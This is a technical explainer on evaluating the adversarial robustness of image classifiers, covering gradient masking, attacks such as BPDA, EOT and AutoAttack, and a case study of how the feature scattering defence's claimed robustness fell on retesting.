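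Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. Both 0.52 and 0.53 become 0.5, so a very small change has no effect on the loss and the computed gradient is zero. With no gradient to follow, PGD leaves the image unchanged. But a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier's input then changes by 0.1, more than three times the budget, so the rounding may make the network easier to fool even though it stops PGD.

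A masked gradient is also no obstacle to transfer attacks or to query attacks that work without gradients.

### Three forms of masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes two kinds of gradient masking. The first develops during training, as it can in networks trained against FGSM, and the second results from a defence's design. The paper calls the second kind obfuscated gradients and divides it into three forms.

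Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of rounding, image compression or numerical errors. Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each prediction, such as how to resize the image. The attacker computes the gradient for one random draw, but the next prediction uses a different one.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process the image in many successive steps before classifying it. The gradient passes back through every step, and each one rescales it. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth at each step reaches the pixels at less than 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by a tenth at each step becomes almost 14,000 times larger.

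Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then looked at the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Nine papers argued robustness against white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients:

| Method | What it does | Form of masking | Test images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
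| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to neighbouring ones | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
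| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one that a generator can draw | Vanishing | Digits | 55% |

They count the first six as wholly circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. "Wholly" is slightly too strong, since two of the six kept 5% and 9% accuracy, but neither figure is useful protection. Some of the papers also combined their method with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the method alone. Local intrinsic dimensionality's inventors had presented it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. The other two of the nine papers used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not push their accuracy below what they had claimed.

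All the attacks stayed within each paper's own threat model, so the problem was weak testing against the attacker each paper described, rather than the assumption of too weak an attacker.

### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around shattered gradients. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which computes the network's output from the image, and a backward pass, which computes how each pixel value affected that output. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the step that shatters the gradients with a smooth substitute only on the backward pass.

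Many defences first clean the image with some function g and then pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. The cleaned image has to resemble the original, or the classifier would fail on normal inputs, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest substitute for g is therefore a function that changes nothing, whose slope is 1:

gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x)

In the rounding example, the pixel value of 0.52 reaches the classifier as 0.5. BPDA computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5 and finds, say, that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. Three steps of 2/255 take the value to 0.528, 0.536 and 0.544, which all still round to 0.5. The fourth takes it to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, so the classifier's input changes and the loss changes with it. Because the direction is only approximately right, BPDA usually needs more steps than PGD does on an undefended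 network.

The forward pass has to use the defence's real component. Using the substitute in both passes would mean attacking a different model, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found worked far less well or not at all.

BPDA can also use a substitute other than the identity. Thermometer encoding with ten levels writes 0.66 as 1111110000, with a 1 for each level that the value exceeds and a 0 for the rest. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere. BPDA replaced the jump with a gradual rise on the backward pass. The encoding's inventors had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the encoding alone, and the attack reduced this to 0% at the same budget and 1% at half that budget.

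They had also reported 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the inner attack used during training. In their own results, examples transferred from another network had lowered accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because a white-box attack should do at least as well as one that doesn't use the weights.

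*Keep It Real* (2025) shows the same pattern in newer defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One compression model, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its own gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under BPDA, with either the identity or a separately trained network as the substitute. Another model, whose reconstructions look more realistic, kept most of its accuracy under the same attacks. Attacks using that model's true gradients were usually the strongest or nearly the strongest, as expected without masking. A failed BPDA attack can therefore support a claim of robustness, though it is weaker evidence than a successful attack.

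### Averaging over randomness

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) began as a method for fooling classifiers with physical objects. An adversarial photograph often stops working when someone prints it and views it from another angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) searched for changes that worked on average over many angles, distances and lighting conditions. At each step they drew a random sample of conditions, computed the gradient for each and followed the average gradient. They 3D-printed a plastic turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two.

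A randomised defence also transforms the image at random, except that the defender makes the transformation instead of the camera. If t is the random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Averaging gradients over several random draws helps because the noise tends to cancel. Suppose the true slope for one pixel value is 1, and the defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The estimated gradient then has the right sign about 63% of the time with a single draw, 85% with an average of ten, and 93% with an average of twenty. PGD takes many steps over thousands of pixel values, so a modest advantage at each step is enough.

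Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in the network, keeping the most active ones more often. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step on a single random draw of the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, which brought accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. To guard against lucky successes, they also tried counting an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, and accuracy was still below 10%.

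The random resizing defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then pads it at random to 331. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its inventors attacked a small fixed set of combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". EOT doesn't need to try them all, because a fresh sample at each step estimates the average over them well enough. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, again counting an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

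Defences can combine both kinds of masking. Two of the input transformations rebuild the image from random pieces or random pixels, a step with no usable gradient. The attack used BPDA for the rebuilding and EOT for the randomness, and it cut accuracy from over 60% to 0%.

### Searching where the defence changes nothing

The paper's third remedy, reparameterisation, addresses vanishing gradients. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both assume that adversarial examples are unlikely images, so they replace each input with a more likely one nearby. Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. Defense-GAN searches for the z whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies that picture.

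Computing a gradient through the whole search is difficult. The attacker can instead choose z directly and look for a picture G(z) that resembles the original digit but is misclassified. The gradient then passes through the generator only once. If the search worked perfectly, the defence would leave such a picture unchanged, since the generator can produce it. The attack found one for every image, and the average change was only about 1.4 times that needed to fool the undefended classifier.

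These examples did not fool Defense-GAN in practice, because its imperfect search often returned a slightly different picture, which removed the attack's effect. BPDA succeeded on 45% of images, so Defense-GAN counts as only partly circumvented. The idea behind the defence had failed completely. Defense-GAN's remaining robustness came from errors in the search, and a better attack on the search could remove it.

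The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. It dismissed a full white-box attack because the gradients vanished and took too much computation. BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

### When the loss saturates

A network can also mask its gradients without any added step, by being very confident. If three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.87. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class, which gives −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by lowering the first logit and raising the other two, mainly the second.

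Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the network's decision on every image unchanged, but the probability of the correct class rises to about 0.999999998 and the largest entries in the gradient shrink to about 2 in a billion. Small values alone don't hinder PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs, but rounding can. In the usual 32-bit format, the numbers just below 1 are about 6 in 100 million apart, so the computer stores the probability as exactly 1 and the gradient entry for the correct class becomes exactly 0. The entry for the second class stays nonzero here, but it also becomes 0 if the gap between the logits is large enough.

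Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, where they trained classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image the two logits were about 49 and −49, so the probability of the wrong class was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computer rounded this to zero, and the whole gradient vanished. One network appeared to classify every attacked image correctly at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the entire image. With a different loss, the same attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

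A second network, trained on harder ballots, showed another symptom. Its accuracy under attack rose from 17% to 65% as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. With the other loss, accuracy was zero at every budget tested. Biggio and colleagues had already found flat outputs and near-zero gradients in undefended malware detectors in 2013, although Mahmood and colleagues believed their own work was the first to find gradient masking in models without a defence.

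Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Write z_y for the correct class's logit, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three highest logits in order:

DLR = −(z_y − highest logit of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃)

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 50, 30 and 10, it is −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is also −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number or adding a constant to them changes neither the decision nor the loss. The loss is negative while the network classifies the input correctly and becomes positive once another class has a higher logit than the correct one.

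The numerator alone is an older loss from Carlini and Wagner. It also avoids saturation from the softmax, but it goes from −2 to −20 in this example, so extreme scaling could still cause numerical trouble. In Croce and Hein's comparison, it did up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better. Attacks on the ballot classifiers had to use the numerator because DLR needs at least three classes.

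### The four parts of AutoAttack

To use BPDA or EOT, someone has to work out why PGD fails on a defence. AutoAttack requires much less of the user because Croce and Hein built it from four attacks with fixed settings, so that anyone could run the same test on any classifier.

The first part is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD has a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget (16/255 for a budget of 8/255) and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far. The shrinking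 step size lets the attack explore widely at first and search more finely near the end. Each step also keeps some of the previous step's direction.

The second part is APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss. Each run picks one wrong class t and tries to raise its logit above the correct one:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

The old denominator has to change because it would fail when t is the third-highest class. In the example with logits 5, 3 and 1, both the numerator and the denominator would be 5 − 1, so the loss would stay at −1 however the logits moved. AutoAttack makes nine such runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On colour photographs, this nearly always beat the untargeted version with five random starts. One network kept 48.4% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted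 one.

Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step-size rule. Over 43 models, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. The APGD rule lowered this to 54.0%, and changing to the untargeted DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

The third part is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget, whereas FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. It treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to the decision boundary:

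distance = gap between the two logits / length of the gradient of that gap

If the gap between two logits is 2 and its gradient has length 5, the estimated ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.4. Making the logits ten times larger raises the gap to 20 and the gradient's length to 50, so the distance is still 0.4. FAB moves to the estimated boundary while staying close to the original image. If the model's prediction changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and tries again from there. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds lies within the budget, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every budget.

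For example, one CIFAR-10 network, trained with a new loss, had a claimed robust accuracy of 31.4%. Its accuracy was 90.2% under PGD on the cross-entropy loss. When Croce and Hein divided its logits by a million, which did not change its predictions, PGD reduced its accuracy to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

The last part, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues' *Square Attack* (2019), uses no gradient. It first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, shifting every colour value up or down by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a random square and resets the change inside it, again to the full budget up or down in each colour. It keeps the new square only if the scores move towards a wrong answer. With AutoAttack's settings on CIFAR-10, the squares shrink from 29 pixels wide to 4 over the course of 5,000 queries. Squares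 suit image networks because the first layer processes small square patches. On one ImageNet network, using squares instead of random scattered changes cut the average number of queries from 339 to 73.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It had seemed to withstand fairly large ℓ2 changes. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD reduced its accuracy to 69.2%, or to 36.0% with 100 random starts. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The apparent ℓ2 robustness was almost entirely due to gradient masking, although the network's ℓ∞ robustness has held up well.

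### Why the worst result counts

AutoAttack counts the network as failing on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1, 2 and 3 out of five, and another fools it on images 3 and 4. The network's accuracy is 40% under the first attack and 60% under the second. An attacker who can try both fools it on four of the five images, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%, which is lower than its accuracy under either attack alone.

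Real networks can differ much more from one attack to another. The table gives accuracy in percent for four CIFAR-10 defences from the 2020 study, at budgets of about 8/255:

| Defence | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training loss (Pang and colleagues) | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Regularised gradients (Chan and colleagues) | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
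| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Attacked images and labels (Wang and Zhang) | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |

The first row shows the network with the rescaled logits. In the third, the network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the others to zero, so its output jumps as the image changes. FAB failed on every image that this network classified correctly, while Square Attack, which doesn't need a smooth function, did best. Anyone who ran only one of the four attacks would have badly misjudged at least one of these defences.

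Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had claimed for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, one of which used feature scattering, and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack measured robust accuracy 0.03 points above the claimed figure. That model's developers had already attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The targeted DLR attack alone found lower accuracy than claimed for 45 of the 49 models, while cross-entropy APGD alone did so for only 21.

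For randomised defences, the researchers changed APGD to average 20 gradients per step, as in EOT, and Square Attack to keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 predictions. They mostly left out FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where a little randomness can undo the attack. All nine results were lower than claimed, seven by more than 10 points. Cross-entropy was the best loss for these defences because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the answer has changed, which makes the error more likely to persist on the next random draw.

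The comparison isn't perfectly even because some of the original papers had evaluated on only part of the test set. Several research groups also did not reply or could not supply a model. If weaker defences were more likely to be missing, the published record as a whole was worse than these counts suggest.

### What a fixed set of attacks can miss

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool of RobustBench. Like any attack, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The k-winners-take-all network kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 8.0% on a sample of 500 images under Square Attack with ten restarts and twice as many queries.

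The bound can be loose even where nothing obvious has gone wrong. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble the set of attacks. Starting from an empty set, the program repeatedly added the combination of attack and number of steps that fooled the most additional images per step. They built one set for each distance on a single adversarially trained network and tested the sets on 45 leading RobustBench defences. The new sets did at least as well as existing ones on 44 of the defences, and on 29 they gave a lower robust accuracy than previously reported.

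A fixed set also runs the same procedure whatever the defence does. The standard version has no BPDA, so if a defence compresses or rounds the image, three of its four attacks may receive useless gradients and the result depends on 5,000 queries of Square Attack. The user has to notice this and supply a substitute for the blocked step, and also has to select the averaging for random defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that masking still distorts results for TRADES and for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, where standard software can compute the wrong gradient. It finds no single procedure that covers deterministic defences, random defences, and systems that combine text with images or act as agents.

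AutoAttack is also public and unchanging, so researchers who try many designs and publish the one with the best score may select, even without meaning to, for whatever its four attacks handle badly. A defence is much less likely to pass by accident against an attack written for it, because the attack's designer starts from the finished defence.

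## Feature scattering

Feature scattering is one of the 13 defences whose robust accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when Croce and Hein retested them. It is a form of adversarial training, so it has no rounding step or random transformation for an attacker to work around. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, reported 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about four points more than TRADES. AutoAttack lowered this figure to 36.64%. NeurIPS published the paper's reviews, which show what the referees suspected before the retest and why they accepted the paper anyway.

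### Why the attack ignores the labels

In Mądry's method, the inner attack uses each image's correct label to determine how to change it. Zhang and Wang objected to this partly because of label leaking, in which the network learns to read the label from the perturbation. Their other objection, explained on their project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training* (2019), is that a label-guided attack pushes every image towards the current decision boundary, regardless of where the other images are. Many attacked images then crowd into the same region, so the network trains on a batch whose structure no longer resembles that of real data.

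Feature scattering doesn't use labels to generate the attack. It searches for small changes to a batch of images that make the network's outputs for the whole batch as different as possible from its outputs for the clean batch. The network then trains on the perturbed images using their labels.

### One training step

Zhang and Wang trained on batches of 60 images. The program first adds random noise to each clean image x, within the perturbation budget, to get a starting point x′. It runs both batches through the network and records the features of each image, which here are simply its ten logits. It then computes a cost for every pair of a clean image i and a perturbed image j:

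cost(i, j) = 1 − f(xᵢ) · f(x′ⱼ) / (‖f(xᵢ)‖ ‖f(x′ⱼ)‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of logits. The cost is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change the cost.

A batch of 60 gives 3,600 costs, and the program has to turn them into a single distance between the two batches. It uses optimal transport, which can be pictured as moving sand. Each clean image holds 1/60 of the sand, each perturbed image must receive 1/60, and moving sand from i to j costs cost(i, j) per unit. The distance D is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

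D = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · cost(i, j)

Here Tᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from i to j, and each row and column of T adds up to 1/60.

Finding the exact plan for every batch would be slow, so Zhang and Wang used the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds an approximate plan quickly. It adds a small reward for spreading the sand over many routes. The best plan then has the form

Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ · e^(−cost(i, j)/γ) · bⱼ

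where γ sets the size of the reward. The algorithm starts with the middle factor, rescales the rows to the right totals, then the columns, then the rows again, until both are right. With a small γ, nearly all the sand takes the cheapest routes. Zhang and Wang set γ to 0.01.

The program now holds T fixed and computes how D would change with each pixel value of the perturbed images. It takes one step that increases D:

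x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇D))

This is the PGD update with D in place of the loss. The random noise at the start is essential because, without it, every clean image would have an identical copy in the other batch, and D and its gradient would be zero. TRADES needs a noisy start for the same reason.

Finally, the network trains on the perturbed images with cross-entropy and smoothed labels. An ordinary label gives the correct class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Zhang and Wang used a smoothing of 0.5, which gives the correct class 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the nine wrong classes, or about 0.056 each. They reasoned that scattering spreads out the features, so the labels should be more spread out too.

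The attack takes one gradient step per batch, compared with seven in Mądry's CIFAR-10 training. The matching and the extra pass for the clean images add back some of the computation this saves.

### A batch of two images

Suppose a batch has two images and the network gives each one two features. The clean features are (1, 0) for image A and (0, 1) for image B. After some perturbation, they are (0.6, 0.8) for A and (0.8, 0.6) for B. All four lists have length 1, so each cost is 1 minus the product of the two lists:

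| | Perturbed A (0.6, 0.8) | Perturbed B (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Clean B (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Pairing each clean image with its own perturbed version gives an average feature distance of 0.4. Pairing clean A with perturbed B and clean B with perturbed A gives 0.2, so the optimal plan uses that pairing and D is 0.2. Each image's features have moved a long way, but the two images have largely swapped places, so the features as a set have moved much less.

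With γ = 0.01, Sinkhorn finds practically the same plan. The middle factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the low-cost pairs and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the high-cost pairs, so almost no sand moves between the high-cost pairs. With γ = 0.2, about 27% of the sand would move between them, and the plan's transport cost would rise to 0.25.

If the images instead move just as far in the opposite directions, to (0.6, −0.8) for A and (−0.8, 0.6) for B, the cost of pairing each image with itself is still 0.4, but the cost of each cross pair is now 1.8. The optimal plan therefore pairs each image with itself, and D is 0.4. To increase D, the batch has to move as a whole to places where there were no clean features.

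This is what Zhang and Wang meant by using the relations between samples, but it has a drawback. If A and B belong to different classes, an attacker wants A to look like B and B to look like A, yet D is only half as large for that exchange as for the outward move. Once the plan pairs perturbed A with clean B, increasing D even pushes A's features away from B's and back towards where they started. D is reduced only for exchanges. If A moved to B's position and B stayed put, no plan would give a smaller D than pairing each image with itself. Still, the training perturbations need not be the ones that most threaten the classifier.

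### The reported results

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Zhang and Wang reported 90.0% clean accuracy for feature scattering. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 70.5%, compared with 44.9% for their own copy of Mądry's method. When they ran PGD for 100 steps with the older Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, accuracy was 60.6% for feature scattering and 45.4% for the Mądry copy.

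They also replaced parts of the method to see which mattered. Measured robustness was lower when they used random noise or a label-guided attack instead of feature scattering, and when they paired each clean image with its own perturbed copy instead of using the optimal plan. These comparisons suggested that both the label-free attack and the matching were useful, but they relied on the same PGD attacks as the main result.

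Accuracy under 100-step PGD also depended on batch size. It was 58.7% with batches of 40 images and 68.4% with batches of 60, and larger batches brought no further gain. Zhang and Wang explained that more images make matching easier. The difference could also mean that masking is stronger in some runs than in others, as in the TRADES networks on CIFAR-100, where batch size affected how often masking appeared.

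### What the reviewers suspected

All three reviews that NeurIPS published raised doubts about the tests. One reviewer gave the paper a 5 and named gradient masking as a major concern. Feature scattering had 68.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD with cross-entropy and 60.6% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The reviewer pointed out that the two losses give similar results after that many steps on models like Mądry's. The eight-point gap suggests that at least one of the attacks, and perhaps both, is failing to find adversarial examples.

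The paper's transfer results looked even stranger. Adversarial images built on an undefended network lowered accuracy to 59.7%, slightly below the accuracy under the strongest white-box attack, even though such images hardly affected Mądry's network.

Another reviewer leaned towards rejection, objecting that the evaluation included no gradient-free attack and that accuracy was still falling as the number of attack steps grew. This reviewer also asked whether a simpler remedy for label leaking, such as guessing the labels, would work as well. The third reviewer was favourable but had never seen label smoothing as heavy as 0.5 in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and asked for results with less smoothing or none.

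Zhang and Wang replied that they had mistakenly entered white-box results for most of the figures in the transfer table. The correct figures were between 88.7% and 89.0%. They added attacks of 1,000 steps, which lowered accuracy to 66.4% with cross-entropy and 58.8% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The gap between the losses was still 7.6 points, which they attributed to training the model with a one-step, label-free attack.

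They also supplied plots in which the loss rose and then levelled off quickly in 20 runs from different random starts. The plots helped persuade the reviewer who had scored the paper 5, but the loss can also level off when gradient masking blocks the attack. The loss stayed between about 0.66 and 0.76 throughout, so the correct class kept a probability of at least 0.47, close to the target of 0.5 set by the smoothed labels. The attack had therefore hardly changed the output, which could mean either that the model was robust or that PGD was stuck.

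Zhang and Wang tested feature scattering against a greedy local search, an attack that doesn't use gradients. Accuracy was 89.9% under this attack and 90.0% on clean images, so the attack had almost no effect. The reviewer who had asked for such a test thought the attack looked weak and wanted others, but still moved to recommending acceptance. For comparison, Zhang and Wang also trained a network on attacks aimed at randomly chosen classes, which is another way of avoiding label leaking. Its accuracy was 49.9% and 48.5% under 100-step attacks with the two losses, which seemed far worse than feature scattering.

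The first reviewer raised the score from 5 to 7, citing the corrected table, the plots, the stronger attacks and the promise to release the code, but remained uneasy that a basic check had gone wrong unnoticed. The third reviewer urged Zhang and Wang to release the trained model before the conference, or at least allow a private test, and objected to how they had combined repeated runs of an attack.

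The area chair accepted the paper in a decision also published by NeurIPS, and asked for more gradient-free attacks and further ablations. The area chair also called the paper's only theorem "meaningless". The theorem expressed the training objective as the average loss plus a penalty that couples the images in a batch. Because the paper did not define "coupled", one could write any objective this way by subtracting the average loss and calling the remainder the penalty.

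The reviewers had found the right problem. Correcting the transfer table removed the most obvious reason for suspicion, but the gap between the losses had been the better clue, and the reply did not resolve it. The reviewers' insistence on a release proved more useful than the extra experiments. Zhang published the code and a reference CIFAR-10 model, which let outsiders test the network itself instead of training a copy that might differ.

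### The retest

Croce and Hein obtained the following results on the public model, which had 89.98% clean accuracy:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 64.42% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% |
| FAB | 38.48% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 37.29% |
| All four | 36.64% |

Mądry's network kept 44.04% accuracy under the same four attacks, so feature scattering went from leading it by about 15 points to trailing it by more than seven. Feature scattering still had almost three points more clean accuracy, and it was far more robust than an undefended network, whose accuracy PGD reduces to about zero. But fast adversarial training, another one-step method, had kept 43.21%, although with lower clean accuracy.

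The choice of loss mattered most. Replacing PGD with APGD but keeping cross-entropy gave an accuracy of 64.42%, higher than the paper's own 60.6%. Untargeted DLR with five restarts lowered accuracy to 48.96%, and targeting one wrong class at a time lowered it by almost 12 points more. For Mądry's network, the same change made less than two points' difference.

Square Attack, which never computes a gradient, also beat cross-entropy APGD by five points. On Mądry's network it did more than eight points worse, as expected without gradient masking. The reviewer had wanted this kind of evidence from a gradient-free attack, but the greedy search used in the reply had been too weak to provide it.

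A third group reached a similar conclusion in *RayS* (2020), using an attack with even less information, since it sees only the predicted label. The attack starts with a direction in which every pixel value increases and finds how far the image has to move along it before the label changes. It then reverses the direction for one block of the image at a time, beginning with large blocks. It tests each new direction with one query at the shortest distance found so far. If the label has changed there, the attack searches for the new, shorter distance. Otherwise it drops that direction.

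In a test on 1,000 images, with up to 40,000 queries for each, RayS reduced the accuracy of feature scattering to 44.5%, about 28 points lower than under PGD. On Mądry's network, PGD was the stronger attack, as is usual, with accuracy of 50.6% under 100-step PGD and 54.0% under RayS. AutoAttack gives a tighter bound for both networks, but it is unlikely to share a flaw with RayS, which uses neither gradients nor scores. Feature scattering is less accurate than Mądry's method under both RayS and AutoAttack.

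On their project page, Zhang and Wang still attribute the improvement to the model "instead of gradient masking", citing the white-box and transfer results. The page does not mention the retest. The transfer results can't rule out gradient masking, because transferred adversarial examples also barely affect networks much less robust than Zhang and Wang claimed theirs was.

### The same pattern in related methods

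Three other methods from the same period show a similar pattern. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018), which the same two researchers published before feature scattering, perturbs both the image and the label. Its attack takes one step from a random start towards the most confusing class, the wrong class with the highest probability. The method also moves some of the label's weight from the correct class to the wrong classes. If they all receive equal shares, this is ordinary label smoothing.

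Adversarial interpolation training, by Zhang and Xu, also generates both altered images and altered labels. Sensible adversarial training, by Kim and Wang, stops the inner attack as soon as the image fools the network. AutoAttack gave these results, in percent, at a budget of 8/255:

| Method | Clean | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
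| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Sensible training | 91.51 | 57.23 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 61.30 | 34.22 |
| Bilateral training | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 66.77 | 26.93 |

The two APGD columns differ by half a point for Mądry's network and by 20 to 40 points for the others. Among these five networks, higher clean accuracy goes with lower robust accuracy. This was not apparent from the claimed figures, in which four methods seemed to improve both.

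RayS reduced accuracy to 46.9% for adversarial interpolation and 42.5% for sensible training, again below Mądry's network. Sensible training is the one related method on which Square Attack was weaker than cross-entropy APGD, so that comparison alone would not have revealed the problem. RayS still lowered its accuracy about 18 points further than 100-step PGD did.

The bilateral paper shows how a researcher could reach such a defence in good faith. Wang and Zhang compared the squared length of the loss gradient on test images and found an average of 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. They inferred that small gradients might make a network robust, and designed their method to produce them. They argued that if the loss is flat around an image, the network is hard to attack however many steps the attacker takes. This holds for an attacker who follows this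 gradient from that image, but the loss can be flat near the image and rise steeply further away, still within the perturbation budget.

In hindsight, one of Wang and Zhang's results looks like a warning sign. Their bilateral network trained with a budget of 4/255, the one in the table, seemed more robust at 8/255 than one trained at 8/255, scoring 60.3% compared with 53.6% under 200-step PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Training on weaker attacks should not normally give better protection against stronger ones. Wang and Zhang had ruled out masking because transfer attacks were weaker than white-box attacks, much as the feature scattering paper did a year later.

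### Label smoothing

Heavy smoothing, or something close to it, is common to several of these methods and has the most direct evidence against it. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, derived how it changes the logits. Let Mᵢ be the lead of the correct class's logit over that of wrong class i, α the amount of smoothing and K the number of classes. The training loss is then

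loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−Mᵢ)) + (α/K) · Σ Mᵢ

with both sums over the wrong classes. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the leads grow, so ordinary training always has a reason to increase them. The second term penalises large leads. The loss is lowest when the two balance, and for ten classes and α = 0.9 that happens at a lead of 0.75. Fu and colleagues found that the logits of a network trained this way ran from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 without smoothing.

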